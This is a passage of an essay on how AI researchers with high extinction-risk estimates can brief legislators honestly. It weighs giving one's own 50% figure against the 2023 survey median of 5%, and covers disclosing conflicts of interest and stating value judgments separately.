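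People sometimes tell Soares that he is trying to avoid a choice between honesty and effectiveness. He thinks the two usually go together, so in his view Schneider's bind hardly exists. But if researchers should be blunt only because it works, they should stop when it doesn't. The better argument for bluntness is that a legislator who asks for an expert's opinion is entitled to hear it, whether or not it helps the expert's cause.

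Some of Soares's other advice is harder to reconcile with honesty. He recommends treating the danger as obvious and asking sceptics what they know that Nobel laureates and the most cited researchers don't. Those researchers agree that the danger deserves attention, but most of them don't share his confidence that superintelligence would kill everyone. A listener could easily conclude that they do.

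### Speaking for the field

Others think a researcher with an extreme view should mostly describe what experts believe. Legislators invite her because of her expertise and may assume that her colleagues agree with her. They can also dismiss one person's alarming number more easily than a deep division among experts. On this view, telling legislators that experts can't agree whether AI is safe is more accurate and more persuasive than telling them that she thinks we will all die.

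A true statement about researchers as a group can still mislead if a researcher uses it to conceal her own view. "We aren't sure" is true of AI researchers collectively, but it would be misleading if Roman Yampolskiy said it, because he puts the risk at 99.99%.

Having every researcher speak for the field also creates a practical problem, because a field can report its opinion accurately only if its members are willing to state their own. Suppose most researchers privately raise their estimates from 5% to 20% but keep telling legislators that the median is 5%. Nobody outside the field will find out that opinion has changed until someone runs a new survey, and the most recent published answers to the AI Impacts question are already three years old. In 1989, climate scientists were similarly reluctant to back James Hansen in public, though many largely agreed with him in private.

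### A researcher at 50% briefs a legislature

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. A legislature invites her to testify, and she knows that the median answer to the same question in 2023 was 5%. If she gives only the 5% figure, everything she says is true, but the legislators won't learn that she thinks the risk is ten times as high. If she gives only her own 50% estimate, they may think it is the normal view.

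The omission matters because it could change their decision. Suppose they would pause AI development if the risk were above 6%, and think that either she or the median is right. If $w$ is the chance that she is, they should pause when

$$50\% \times w + 5\% \times (1-w) > 6\%, \quad \text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{1}{45}.$$

They only have to think there is more than about a 2% chance that she is right. That threshold would rise to about 11% if they compared her estimate with the superforecasters' 0.38% instead of the median. By the same arithmetic, anyone willing to name a high number would have a lot of influence, so they also need to hear her reasons.

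She can give both figures in one sentence:

I think AI is about as likely as not to wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, but the median estimate among researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5%.

That is short enough for television and hard to quote without its second half. Written evidence can include the caveats, in line with Schneider's advice to publish at several lengths.

She should also say whether the 50% already takes her colleagues' opinions into account. Suppose it comes only from her own reasoning, and giving her colleagues' 5% equal weight would lower it to 27.5%. If she reports the 27.5% without explaining how she got it, the legislators may average it with the 5% and arrive at about 16%, counting her colleagues twice. It would be clearer to report the 50% as the result of her own reasoning and the 27.5% as her estimate after considering her colleagues' views.

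Besides her colleagues' median, she should tell the legislators that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so her view is unusual but not unique. She should also give the best reasons others have for disagreeing with her. It would be misleading to replace the 5% with the safety leaders' 25% just because the higher figure makes her look less extreme. If she used both, she would have to explain who answered each survey.

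If she works for an AI company, she should say so, and say whether she owns shares in it, whether it reviewed her evidence and whether she is speaking for it. Companies have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down, so the legislators won't know which way to adjust her number, but they can ask better questions. If her company officially rates the risk of its current models as low, she should explain how that fits with her 50%. If her estimate rests partly on confidential results, she should say that they exist, even if she can't describe them, because the legislators may have the power to demand them.

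A researcher may recommend a pause, but should say that this depends on how she weighs the risk against the benefits of AI. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers state such values as separate premises and offer several sets of policies to suit different goals. The researcher could describe one set for legislators who want the lowest risk of extinction, and another for those who would accept more risk to get new medicines sooner.

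Which figure she gives first can depend on why she is there. If she represents an official panel, she should start with its findings, because the legislators invited the panel. If they invited her for her own judgment, she can start with the 50%. In either case, the median doesn't answer a legislator who asks what she personally thinks.
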